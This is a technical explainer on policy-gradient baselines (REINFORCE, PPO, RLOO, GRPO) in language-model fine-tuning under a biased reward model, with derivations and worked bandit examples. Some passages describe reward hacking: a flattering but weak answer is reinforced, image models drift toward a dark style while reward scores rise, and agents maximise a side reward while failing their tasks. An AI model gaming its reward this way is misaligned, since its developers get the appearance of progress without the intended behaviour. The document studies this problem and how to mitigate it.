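# Reward baselines in policy-gradient fine-tuning when the reward model is biased

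## Policy gradients, baselines and biased reward models

In policy-gradient fine-tuning, a language model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. Developers use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the rewards come from a second model trained on people's preferences, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code.

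Most of these methods subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the reward before the update. An answer with a reward of 7 then counts as good if the baseline is 5 and as bad if the baseline is 9. A textbook result is that the choice of baseline doesn't change the update when averaged over everything the model might have written. This result dates from work on small neural networks, decades before anyone used it to fine-tune a chatbot. Learned reward models make systematic mistakes, so the questions here are whether the result still holds despite those mistakes and, if it does, what the baseline does in practice.

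### How one update works

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. The true reward is the score an output deserves by the standard the developers intend. Nobody can compute this score for millions of outputs, so training uses a substitute, either a reward model trained to predict human judgements or a verifier that marks each output correct or incorrect.

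*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the training loop. The policy receives a prompt from a dataset and generates an output, which the reward model scores. A frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable the same text was before training, and the trainer subtracts a KL penalty from the score if the policy has drifted far from that copy. The optimiser then takes a small step, and the loop repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches.

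A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so we could treat each token as a separate decision. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that this is unnecessary for human-feedback training, because people judge complete answers and a half-finished one has no true reward. Treating the whole output as a single choice makes the problem a contextual bandit, which has one situation, one choice and one reward. This makes the mathematics much simpler and is enough for nearly everything that follows.

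The simplest update is

θ ← θ + α · r(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and α for the step size. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. (Statisticians call it the score function; to keep it apart from the reward, it appears below as u(y).) A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far in that direction as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

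If every reward is positive, each update pushes up the probability of whatever outputs the policy sampled, good or bad. Training can still work because probabilities must sum to one, so outputs with weaker pushes lose probability to the others. But this effect separates good outputs from bad ones only when averaged over many samples, which is the practical reason for using a baseline.

### The gradient of expected reward

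The update looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from an objective. For one prompt, the expected reward is

J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

with the sum running over all possible outputs. Only π depends on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ_y r(x,y) ∇π(y|x).

Nobody can evaluate this sum, since the number of possible outputs is astronomically large. The way out is the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, which rearranges to ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting gives

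∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) = E[ r(x,y) u(y) ].

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the policy, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling a few outputs and averaging r times u. Each single-sample update is a noisy but, on average, correct estimate of the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The same argument holds when we also average over prompts.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named this family of updates REINFORCE and proved the general result. Williams studied small networks of randomly firing units but noted that the analysis applies to any learner that samples its outputs from a distribution with adjustable parameters. Modern language models do this. His theorem already includes a baseline. The update is a step size times (r − b) times u, and if all parameters share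 the same step size, the average update equals that step size times the gradient of expected reward.

### Why the baseline cancels

Replace r(x,y) by r(x,y) − b(x), where b(x) may depend on the prompt in any way at all but not on the sampled output. The difference this reward minus baseline, called the advantage, makes to the expected gradient is the term

E[ b(x) u(y) ] = b(x) Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = b(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b(x) ∇ 1 = 0.

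The probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Raising the baseline by 3 changes the update for each output, sometimes drastically, but these changes average to exactly zero when each output is weighted by its probability.

The derivation above ignored the fact that the KL penalty contains log π and so depends on the parameters. This dependence adds a constant times E[u(y)] to the gradient, and E[u(y)] is zero by the same argument.

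The reward appears nowhere in the proof. The cancellation therefore holds for a perfect reward, for a reward model that overrates long answers, and for a coin toss. Write the reward model's score as r + e, where r is the true reward and e the error. The expected gradient, with any baseline, is

∇E[r] + ∇E[e].

The first part points towards what the developers want, and the second towards whatever raises the reward model's errors. The accuracy of the reward determines how far their sum departs from the first part. If the reward model scores responses too highly, subtracting a larger baseline does not change the expected update.

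"Bias" has two meanings here. An estimator is biased when its average differs from the quantity it estimates, whereas a reward model is biased when its errors are systematic. A policy-gradient estimator can therefore be unbiased and still estimate the gradient of a biased reward. Lambert's remark that simple baselines can "de-bias" gradients is imprecise, because the average of u(y) is zero with or without a baseline, so there was no bias to remove.

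Equivalently, the expected gradient equals the covariance between the reward and u(y). Shifting the reward of every output to a prompt up or down by the same amount does not change this covariance.

### What the baseline does to the noise

If the average is indifferent to the baseline, the spread around it is not. For a single sample the estimate is (r − b) u, and its total variance (the sum over all parameters) is

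Var(b) = E[ (r − b)² ‖u‖² ] − ‖∇J‖²

where ‖u‖² is the squared length of u. The last term does not contain b. The first, multiplied out, is a quadratic in b:

E[ r² ‖u‖² ] − 2b E[ r ‖u‖² ] + b² E[ ‖u‖² ].

Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum-variance baseline

b⋆ = E[ r ‖u‖² ] / E[ ‖u‖² ].

The variance-minimizing baseline b⋆ is an average of the reward that gives more weight to outputs that would move the parameters further. Using any other baseline b increases the variance by (b − b⋆)² E[‖u‖²].

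Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treated baselines systematically in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. They recognised the baseline as a control variate, an old device from numerical integration that makes an estimate of an average less noisy by subtracting a correlated quantity whose average is already known. The term that a baseline subtracts from the gradient estimate has an average of zero. They studied long-running control problems rather than single choices, derived the optimal baseline for them, and showed that the excess variance of any other baseline is a weighted squared distance from the optimum. They also showed that the average reward, a popular choice of baseline, can be suboptimal.

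Using the average reward as the baseline can give a higher variance than using no baseline, as a small example shows. Suppose a policy has one parameter, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 0.9 for answer A and 0.1 for answer B. Then u(A) is 0.1 and u(B) is −0.9. u(A) is small because the probability of A is already close to 1 and has little room to rise. Let A earn a reward of 1 and B earn 0. The average reward is 0.9, but the minimum-variance baseline is 0.1. With b = 0.1, the update is 0.09 for either answer, so the variance is zero. With b = 0.9, the updates are 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, and the variance is 0.0576. With no baseline, the updates are 0.1 and 0, and the variance is 0.0009, which is 64 times smaller than with the average reward as the baseline.

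Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the task. The average-reward baseline rises to 10.9 and the gradient variance with it stays at 0.0576, while the variance without a baseline rises to about 9.2. The average reward is rarely the optimal baseline, but it follows the general level of the rewards. When that level is far from zero, following it matters much more than the gap between the average and the optimal baseline.

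The average reward is also easier to compute than b⋆. To compute b⋆, a trainer needs the size of the gradient for each separate output, which is awkward to get for a model with billions of parameters. The average needs only the rewards, which the trainer already has. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, proved that for a batch of one the expected reward is the optimal baseline if ‖u‖² is the same for every output, though they expect this condition almost never to hold. They constructed cases in which the optimal baseline is better by an arbitrarily large factor, but in their tests the expected reward usually reduced variance about as well as the optimal baseline.

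Theory did not dictate the habit. Williams said that his results gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another, and reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with a running estimate helps. Early experiments described in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) favoured the variance-minimising value over the average reward. But variance may not be the right criterion. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues point out that the average reward tends to exceed b⋆ as training proceeds, as it does in the two-answer example. They also built bandit problems in which two baselines with equal variance lead to different training outcomes.

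### The baselines in use

The crudest option is b = 0. A less crude one is a single average reward over many prompts, either the mean of the current batch or a moving average over training. Williams described a version that blends the latest reward into a running estimate, and Ahmadian and colleagues use the mean of all rewards so far. A single baseline for all prompts does not adjust for difficulty, so the rewards for all answers to a prompt may fall on the same side of it, below if the prompt is hard and above if it is easy.

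A learned value function handles that. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains an additional network, usually a copy of the language model, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The prediction V serves as the baseline, so it can change from token to token. PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several steps and limits how far they can move the policy. With ρ for the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and A for its advantage, PPO maximises

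min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ).

Clipping stops the update from raising an action's probability once ρ exceeds 1+ε if A is positive, and from lowering it once ρ falls below 1−ε if A is negative. Between those limits, PPO behaves much like the plain policy gradient.

PPO often uses its value function as more than a baseline, which can bias the policy gradient. It usually estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation, where a setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how much the advantage relies on the observed final reward and how much on the value network's predictions at later tokens. At λ = 1, the network is only a baseline, so training it badly adds noise to the gradient without changing its average. Below 1, the network's predictions at later tokens partly replace the reward, so its errors can change the expected gradient. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ in PPO runs on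 a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the training reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased.

The remaining methods dispense with the extra network. The trainer samples K outputs for the same prompt and lets them serve as each other's reference. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Kool and colleagues, the baseline for output i is the mean reward of the other K − 1:

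bᵢ = (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

The other outputs are independent draws, so this baseline does not depend on output i and the cancellation proof applies. Its average equals the expected reward for the prompt.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their DeepSeekMath work, uses the mean of the whole group, output i included, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

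Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and just uses rᵢ − mean. According to *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), training has shifted towards such group methods because they don't need a value network and often perform better than methods whose value network fits poorly. However, group methods give every token in an output the same advantage, and training has to wait for the slowest output in each group.

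The table shows the advantages when a policy gives four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is correct. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The table assumes a batch mean of 0.6 and a value function that predicts 0.3 for this prompt throughout.

| Baseline | Value subtracted | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Batch mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
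| Learned value function (PPO, λ = 1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 0 for the correct answer, 0.33 for the wrong ones | 1 | −0.33 |
| Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean, standardised (GRPO) | 0.25, then division by 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

A group mean that contains the output's own reward breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the output. The breach turns out to be harmless. Separate output i from the rest of the mean:

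rᵢ − (1/K) Σⱼ rⱼ = ((K−1)/K) rᵢ − (1/K) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ = ((K−1)/K) · ( rᵢ − (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ ).

The bracket at the end is the leave-one-out advantage, so including an output's own reward in the baseline shrinks every advantage by the same factor, (K−1)/K, which is 3/4 in the table and 15/16 for a group of sixteen. The update keeps its direction, and a slightly larger step size restores its length. Lambert gives this relation, as do Venkatraman and colleagues, who call the unstandardised version GRPO, a name that can mislead readers comparing formulas across papers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not rescale all advantages equally, because the divisor varies with the prompt and the sampled rewards.

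### When the identity holds

The proof rests on three conditions.

- The outputs must be fresh samples from the current policy, because the cancellation weights each output by its current probability.
- The baseline may use the prompt, a reference answer or other independently sampled outputs, but it must not depend on the output whose advantage it sets (the group mean escapes only because its dependence amounts to a rescaling).
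- The advantage must enter the update as a plain multiplier, with no nonlinear step such as standardisation or clipping in between.

Real training departs slightly from all of these conditions. Lambert says that one to four gradient steps per batch are common, and from the second step on the samples are already slightly stale. The departure was small in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, where clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in a batch on average and switching it off did no harm. It can be larger in large systems that generate samples and train at the same time, because the copy of the model that generates the outputs may lag behind the one being trained.

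### Three kinds of reward error

A reward model can be wrong in ways that have very different consequences for the baseline. Its score can be split into the true reward and three errors:

score = r(x,y) + c(x) + f(x,y) + noise.

The offset c(x) is an amount shared by all outputs to one prompt. Reward models can have offsets because developers usually train them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score for a particular prompt doesn't change the loss, so the data don't determine the level of the scores. In the policy gradient, the offset acts as a baseline with its sign reversed. It drops out of the expected gradient by the proof above and affects only the variance, as in the two-answer example when both rewards rose by 10. Subtracting a leave-one-out or group mean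 removes the offset completely, because that mean includes the same offset, but subtracting a batch mean does not.

Random noise is error that varies each time the same output is scored and averages to zero. Human raters produce some, as do grader models that sample their verdicts. This noise also does not affect the expected gradient, but it adds E[ noise² ‖u‖² ] to the variance. That term does not contain b, so no baseline in this family reduces it, and b⋆ is unchanged. Most learned reward models are deterministic, however, so they make the same error each time they score a given answer. Their errors look random only across many different answers. If the policy comes to produce one answer often, the error on that answer recurs and no longer averages out.

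The third error, f(x,y), depends on some feature of the output, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. Because f varies between answers to the same prompt, it generally has a non-zero covariance with u(y) and contributes ∇E[f] to the expected gradient. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer formatted as a list. Each baseline in the table is subtracted from the rewards of both lists and plain paragraphs, but in expectation the policy still learns to write lists.

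## A worked example with three answers, one of them overrated

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. A is good, B is flattering but weak, and C is bad. The reward model scores A and C correctly but overrates B by 0.5. The numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated exactly from them.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
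| A (good) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B (flattering but weak) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C (bad) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average under the policy | | 0.54 | 0.69 |

A should beat B by 0.4. The error of 0.5 more than cancels that lead, so B comes out ahead by 0.1.

### The average update

The softmax policy here stores one number per answer, called a logit, and turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The logits are the parameters, so the component of the direction u(y) for answer k is 1 − π(k) if k is the sampled answer and −π(k) otherwise. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) write out the resulting algorithm in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. With step size α, score s and baseline b, the logit of the sampled answer y changes by α(s − b)(1 − π(y)), and the logit of every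 other answer k changes by −α(s − b)π(k).

To get the expected change in the logit of answer k, for a step size of 1, average over the answer y that the policy samples:

E[ (s(y) − b)(1{y=k} − π(k)) ] = π(k)(s(k) − b) − π(k)(s̄ − b) = π(k)(s(k) − s̄)

where 1{y=k} equals 1 if the policy samples k and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the mean score under the policy. The baseline drops out, as the general proof requires, and the mean score takes its place. So even a trainer who subtracts nothing is, on average, comparing each answer with the policy's mean score.

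| Expected change in logit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With true rewards | 0.130 | −0.042 | −0.088 |
| With the reward model's scores | 0.055 | 0.063 | −0.118 |
| Difference due to the error | −0.075 | 0.105 | −0.030 |

Overrating B by 0.5 turns a small push against B into a push towards it. It also raises the mean score by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which shrinks A's lead over the mean from 0.26 to 0.11. This cuts the push towards A by more than half, even though the reward model scores A correctly. The higher mean also pushes C down harder, which happens to be right.

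The biased update still improves the policy at this point. For a very small step, the true expected reward rises in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients in the table, which is 0.0149. Training on the true rewards would give 0.0264, so the biased reward model gives about 56 percent of the improvement per unit of step size, and most of that comes from making C less probable. The improvement can't last, because A's advantage over the mean turns negative once the mean score passes 0.8, which happens when B becomes more than seven times as probable as C. From then on, the expected update lowers the logit of A, the best answer, whatever the baseline.

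In a language model, the answers don't have separate parameters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding equation for a policy whose logits are linear in a set of features. Each answer still contributes its probability times its advantage over the mean, but this contribution also moves the logits of other answers with similar features. The three-answer example has no such overlap, but if A and B shared many features, reinforcing B would also raise A's logit.

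### One sample at a time

Training uses sampled answers, and the baseline strongly affects the gradient from a single sample. The table gives each answer's advantage and the total variance of the single-sample gradient, using the formula from the previous section.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.292 |
| 0.616 (minimum variance) | 0.184 | 0.284 | −0.516 | 0.057 |
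| 0.69 (mean score) | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.59 | 0.060 |
| 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0.090 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 0.148 |

With b = 0, the update reinforces whichever answer the policy samples, including C. With the mean score as the baseline, it reinforces A and B and suppresses C. With b = 0.85 it reinforces only B, and with b = 1 it reinforces nothing. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls a baseline pessimistic if it is below every reward and optimistic if it is above every reward, so 0 is pessimistic here and 1 is optimistic.

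It may seem odd that these rows all have the same expected gradient, since at b = 0.85 every sample of A lowers A's logit. The contributions to A's expected change show how the sum comes out:

- At b = 0, samples of A contribute +0.200, samples of B −0.135 and samples of C −0.010.
- At b = 0.85, samples of A contribute −0.0125, samples of B −0.0075 and samples of C +0.075.

Both sets add up to 0.055. In the second, A gains only when C is sampled, because a softmax update that lowers C's logit raises the others. A batch of eight contains no C about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and a trainer with b = 0.85 then lowers A's logit on every sample.

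The example uses a baseline of 0.85 because it lies between the reward model's best and second-best scores. Chung and colleagues call this a gap baseline. They recommend it because every update then raises the probability of the best answer, whichever answer the policy samples, and in their three-answer problem this guarantees convergence to the optimum. The recommendation assumes correct rewards. With the true rewards here, the gap runs from 0.4 to 0.8, and any baseline inside it favours A. The reward model's error gives B the highest score and moves the gap to between 0.8 and 0.9. With a baseline of 0.85, sampling any of the three answers therefore raises the probability of B.

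Using the mean score as the baseline reduces the variance nearly as much as using the minimum-variance baseline, and both cut it to about a fifth of its value at b = 0. Mei and colleagues attribute this benefit to the range of the rewards after subtraction. Their bound on the size of the stochastic gradient contains the square of the largest advantage, which here falls from 0.9 at b = 0 to 0.59 at b = 0.69. But a bound does not determine the variance. At b = 1 the largest advantage is 0.9 again, yet the variance is half of what it is at b = 0.

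A lower variance means that a trainer estimates the gradient of the reward model's score more precisely. That gradient favours B, so none of these variances measures the harm from the error.

### A step of finite size

Suppose the policy samples C and the trainer takes one step of size 1, which is large but keeps the numbers readable. With b = 0, C's advantage is +0.1, so its logit rises by 0.08 while the logits of A and B fall by 0.05 and 0.03. The probability of C, the worst answer, rises from 0.200 to 0.220. With b = 0.69, C's advantage is −0.59, and its probability falls from 0.200 to 0.108.

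The table gives the new probabilities after each possible sample. The averages weight the three samples by their probabilities under the old policy.

| Sampled answer | b = 0: A, B, C | b = 0.69: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.647, 0.205, 0.148 | 0.521, 0.286, 0.193 |
| B | 0.304, 0.537, 0.159 | 0.455, 0.351, 0.194 |
| C | 0.484, 0.296, 0.220 | 0.582, 0.310, 0.108 |
| Average | 0.512, 0.323, 0.166 | 0.513, 0.311, 0.176 |

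The expected gradients are identical, but the expected policies differ. B's probability ends at 0.323 on average without a baseline and at 0.311 with the mean score as the baseline. A step along the exact gradient would take it to 0.312.

This happens because the softmax function is nonlinear. The two baselines produce the same average logits, but the average of a nonlinear function also depends on how widely its inputs spread, which the baseline controls. The textbook identity covers the average update to the parameters, but not the average of nonlinear functions of those parameters, such as the policy's probabilities.

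To leading order, this gap is proportional to the square of the step size, so at a step of 0.1 the two averages for B differ by only about 0.00015, while B's expected gain is about 0.0012. Fine-tuning runs use small learning rates, and a single step rarely moves the policy as far as in the table. But training takes thousands of steps, and each new policy generates the answers for the next step, so an early difference can persist or grow.

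After this one step, the average true reward rises from 0.540 to 0.555 with b = 0 and to 0.552 with the mean score as the baseline (b = 0.69). Although b = 0 raises B more, it comes out slightly ahead because it also lowers C more. But its results vary more with which answer is sampled. If the policy samples B, the true expected reward falls to 0.474 with b = 0 and only to 0.524 with the mean score.

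*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), by several of the researchers behind the bandit paper, shows how such effects can build up over a long training run. It studies natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the sampled answer's probability, so it takes very large steps on rare answers. The variance of these updates is unbounded with or without the mean reward as the baseline. But the method converges to the best answer when it uses that baseline and suitable step sizes, whereas without the baseline it can settle permanently on a bad one. The paper concludes that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive and that variance reduction can't explain the benefit.

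One of its results is that, if the rewards contain no noise, natural policy gradient with the mean reward as the baseline never lowers the expected reward, whichever answer the policy samples. The plain update in the table behaves the same way at b = 0.69. The expected score rises from 0.690 to 0.694 after a sample of A, to 0.699 after B and to 0.755 after C. At b = 0, a sample of C lowers it to 0.675. But these are the reward model's scores, and after a sample of B the true expected reward falls even though the score rises. The baseline therefore makes training raise the biased score more reliably, whether or not the true reward improves.

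### Standardising a group of four

Suppose the policy samples a group of four answers, three of them A and one B. Each A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.9, so the mean is 0.825 and the advantages are −0.025 for each A and +0.075 for B. GRPO divides these by the group's standard deviation, 0.0433, which gives −0.577 for each A and +1.732 for B. Under the true rewards, the mean would be 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.173, and the standardised advantages would be +0.577 for each A and −1.732 for B, so the reward model's error reverses the sign of each standardised advantage without changing its size.

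(These figures divide the summed squares by the group size. Some implementations divide by the group size minus one, which gives 0.5 and 1.5 and changes nothing in the argument.)

Without the division, the wrong update would be only a quarter as large as the right one, because the true gap between A and B is 0.4 in A's favour and the false gap is 0.1 in B's favour. Standardisation removes this difference in size by multiplying the advantages by 1/0.0433, or about 23, in the wrong update and by about 6 in the right one. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that when a group contains only two reward values, the standardised advantages depend only on the fraction of answers that receive each value, not on how far apart the values are.

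*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the size of the resulting update. For rewards of 0 and 1, with k correct answers in a group of G, the GRPO update is √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between the average directions u of the correct and incorrect answers. Standardisation removes the level and scale of the rewards, so the formula holds for any two values. With one B and three A's, the factor is √3/4, or 0.433, so a step of size 1 raises B's logit by 0.433 and lowers A's by the same amount. B's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.469. Subtracting only the group mean would raise it to 0.307.

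As the error on B increases from zero, the standardised update switches suddenly from favouring A to favouring B. At an error of 0.39, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.79, and the update favours A at full strength. At 0.41, it favours B at full strength. If the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, the update passes smoothly through zero, so nearly equal scores produce almost no push either way. Real implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but it is usually far too small to soften this switch.

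In the group A, A, B, C, the low score of C raises the standard deviation to 0.320, and the advantages become 0.469 for each A, 0.781 for B and −1.718 for C. B leads A by 0.31, compared with 2.31 in the group without C. The same false reward gap of 0.1 therefore produces an advantage gap more than seven times as large when no clearly bad answer is present. Lowering the learning rate would not correct this, because it would shrink every group's update by the same factor.

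Summing over every possible group of four shows the effect on the expected update.

| Expected change in logit, groups of four | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, leave-one-out | 0.130 | −0.042 | −0.088 |
| True rewards, standardised | 0.389 | −0.153 | −0.236 |
| Biased scores, leave-one-out | 0.055 | 0.063 | −0.118 |
| Biased scores, standardised | −0.008 | 0.272 | −0.264 |

With the biased scores, the leave-one-out baseline still pushes the best answer, A, up, but the standardised version pushes it slightly down. About 34 percent of groups contain A and B but no C. In these groups, the reward model's error happens to leave A and B nearly tied, with B ahead, and dividing by the standard deviation makes this small gap count as much as a large one. These groups contribute −0.156 to A's expected change, which outweighs the +0.148 from the groups that contain C. With the true rewards,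 standardisation changes the sizes of the expected changes but not their signs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe the same mechanism in image generation and call it "illusory advantage". Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images from one prompt, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns the small differences into large advantages. In their runs, one reward model's scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. They replace each image's score with its win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons within the group that it wins according to a second model. They report less reward hacking and better agreement with the prompts.

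Win rates would not by themselves correct the error in the three-answer example. If the comparison model also preferred B to A every time, and the three A's had equal win rates, the standardised advantages would again be −0.577 and +1.732. Win rates help if the comparison model ranks close pairs more accurately than the scoring model, which Wang and colleagues argue is usually the case.

Wang (2026) ran a more controlled test in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, training language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. The agents received a large reward for completing a task and a small extra reward for improving their predictions of their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the main reward was the same for all of them, and the extra term supplied most of the remaining differences. Standardisation then cancelled the coefficient meant to keep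 that term small. The largest advantages were about the same size with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with agents that predicted their observations almost perfectly but completed at most 1 percent of tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level reached without the extra reward.

The extra reward in these runs was added deliberately, but the algebra is the same for a reward model's mistake. In the group A, A, A, B, the standardised update would be the same whether an error left B ahead by 0.01 or by 0.1.

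## Bandit experiments in which the baseline decides where training ends

In the three-answer example, the baseline changed how far a single step moved the policy. Over a long run, it can also change which answer the policy ends up giving. Chung and colleagues demonstrated this in small bandit problems, whose options are called arms. The rewards in these problems are accurate, so when a run ends on the wrong arm, the optimisation caused the error.

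Most work on baselines has aimed at lower variance, and a standard bound from optimisation theory gives the reason. Let J be the expected reward, g the sampled gradient and L a limit on how quickly the gradient of J can change. One step of size α then gives

E[J(after)] − J(before) ≥ (α − Lα²/2) ‖E[g]‖² − (Lα²/2) Var[g].

The expected gradient is the same for every baseline, so the baseline affects this bound only through the variance of the gradient estimate. If the bound captured everything that matters, two baselines that give the same variance would perform equally well. The baselines b⋆ + ε and b⋆ − ε are such a pair, because they are equally far from the minimum-variance baseline b⋆.

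### Three arms and equal variance

Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient to train a softmax policy on a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. When the policy draws arm a, this method changes only that arm's logit, by α(r − b)/π(a). The starting policy gave the best arm a probability of 0.6 percent and the worst arm 88 percent. They ran 15 trajectories per baseline, with a step size of α = 0.025 and ε = 1/2.

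With a baseline 1/2 below the minimum-variance baseline b⋆, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the arm worth 0.7. With b⋆ + 1/2, every run ended on the best arm, sometimes slowly, and stayed close to the path the exact gradient would have taken. The results for b⋆ fell in between, with some runs ending on the 0.7 arm. Using the policy's mean reward as the baseline also led to the best arm, but so slowly that the researchers trained this version for twice as many steps when they repeated the experiment with 40 runs.

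They explain the difference by the sign of r − b. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the sampled arm usually becomes more likely, whether it is good or bad, and the policy then samples it again. They call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the sampled arm usually becomes less likely and the policy keeps trying others. This non-committal behaviour slows convergence but makes the policy less likely to get stuck.

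The results depended heavily on the starting policy. When it was uniform, b⋆ and the mean reward both worked very well as baselines, and only b⋆ − 1/2 still led some runs to the wrong arm. Every run with the high baseline found the best arm, but rewards fluctuated more than with b⋆.

### How a run gets trapped

The mechanism is easier to see with two arms, a better one with reward 1 and a worse one with reward 0. The policy draws the better arm with probability p, which is the logistic function of a single parameter θ. With baseline b, the natural gradient estimate is (1 − b)/p after a draw of the better arm and b/(1 − p) after a draw of the worse one. Its average is 1 for any b, its variance is (1 − p − b)²/(p(1 − p)), and the minimum-variance baseline is 1 − p. The table gives the values when p = 0.1.

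| Baseline | Update after the better arm (10% of draws) | Update after the worse arm (90% of draws) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +20 | −1.11 | 1 | 40.1 |
| 0.9 (minimum variance) | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.8 | −18 | +3.11 | 1 | 40.1 |

The baselines b = −1 and b = 2.8 give steps with the same mean and variance, but the typical steps point in opposite directions. With b = −1, nine draws in ten move the policy away from the better arm, and the tenth moves it a long way back. With b = 2.8, nine draws in ten move it towards the better arm. Each step also changes the probabilities for the next draw, so with b = −1, every draw of the worse arm makes the large correction less likely.

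Chung and colleagues ran this problem 100 times at each of three step sizes, with b = −1 and 200 steps per run. The share of runs that ended on the worse arm was 5 percent at the smallest step size, 14 percent at the middle one and 22 percent at the largest. Larger steps also made the policy settle sooner, whichever arm it settled on.

More training would not have rescued all of these runs. The paper's Proposition 1 states that, for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, there is a positive probability that the policy picks the worse arm at every step forever. From a given starting point, that probability is the infinite product

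(1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

where p_t is the probability of the better arm after t draws of the worse one. An infinite product of numbers below 1 is often zero. It stays above zero exactly when the p_t add up to a finite total, and here they do. Each draw of the worse arm lowers θ by α|b|/(1 − p), which is at least α|b|. After t such draws, p_t is therefore at most e^(θ₀ − α|b|t), and these terms shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, whose sum is finite. Starting from even odds with b = −1 and a step size of 0.5, the product comes to about 0.24, so nearly a quarter of such runs would never once pick the better arm.

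Proposition 2 covers baselines that stay a fixed distance ε from the minimum-variance value 1 − p as the policy changes.

- If ε is below −1, the policy converges to the worse arm with positive probability.
- If ε lies between −1 and 1, the policy converges in probability to the better arm.
- If ε is 1 or more, the policy at some point comes as close as one likes to always picking the better arm, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it stays there.

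The variance, ε²/(p(1 − p)), is the same for ε = 2 and ε = −2, but the results are quite different. A high baseline also causes problems when the policy is close to the right answer. With ε = 1.9 and p = 0.9, each draw of the better arm lowers θ by 1.11 times the step size, so the policy keeps moving away from that arm. The researchers could not determine what happens at ε = −1, though some of their runs there also seemed to get stuck.

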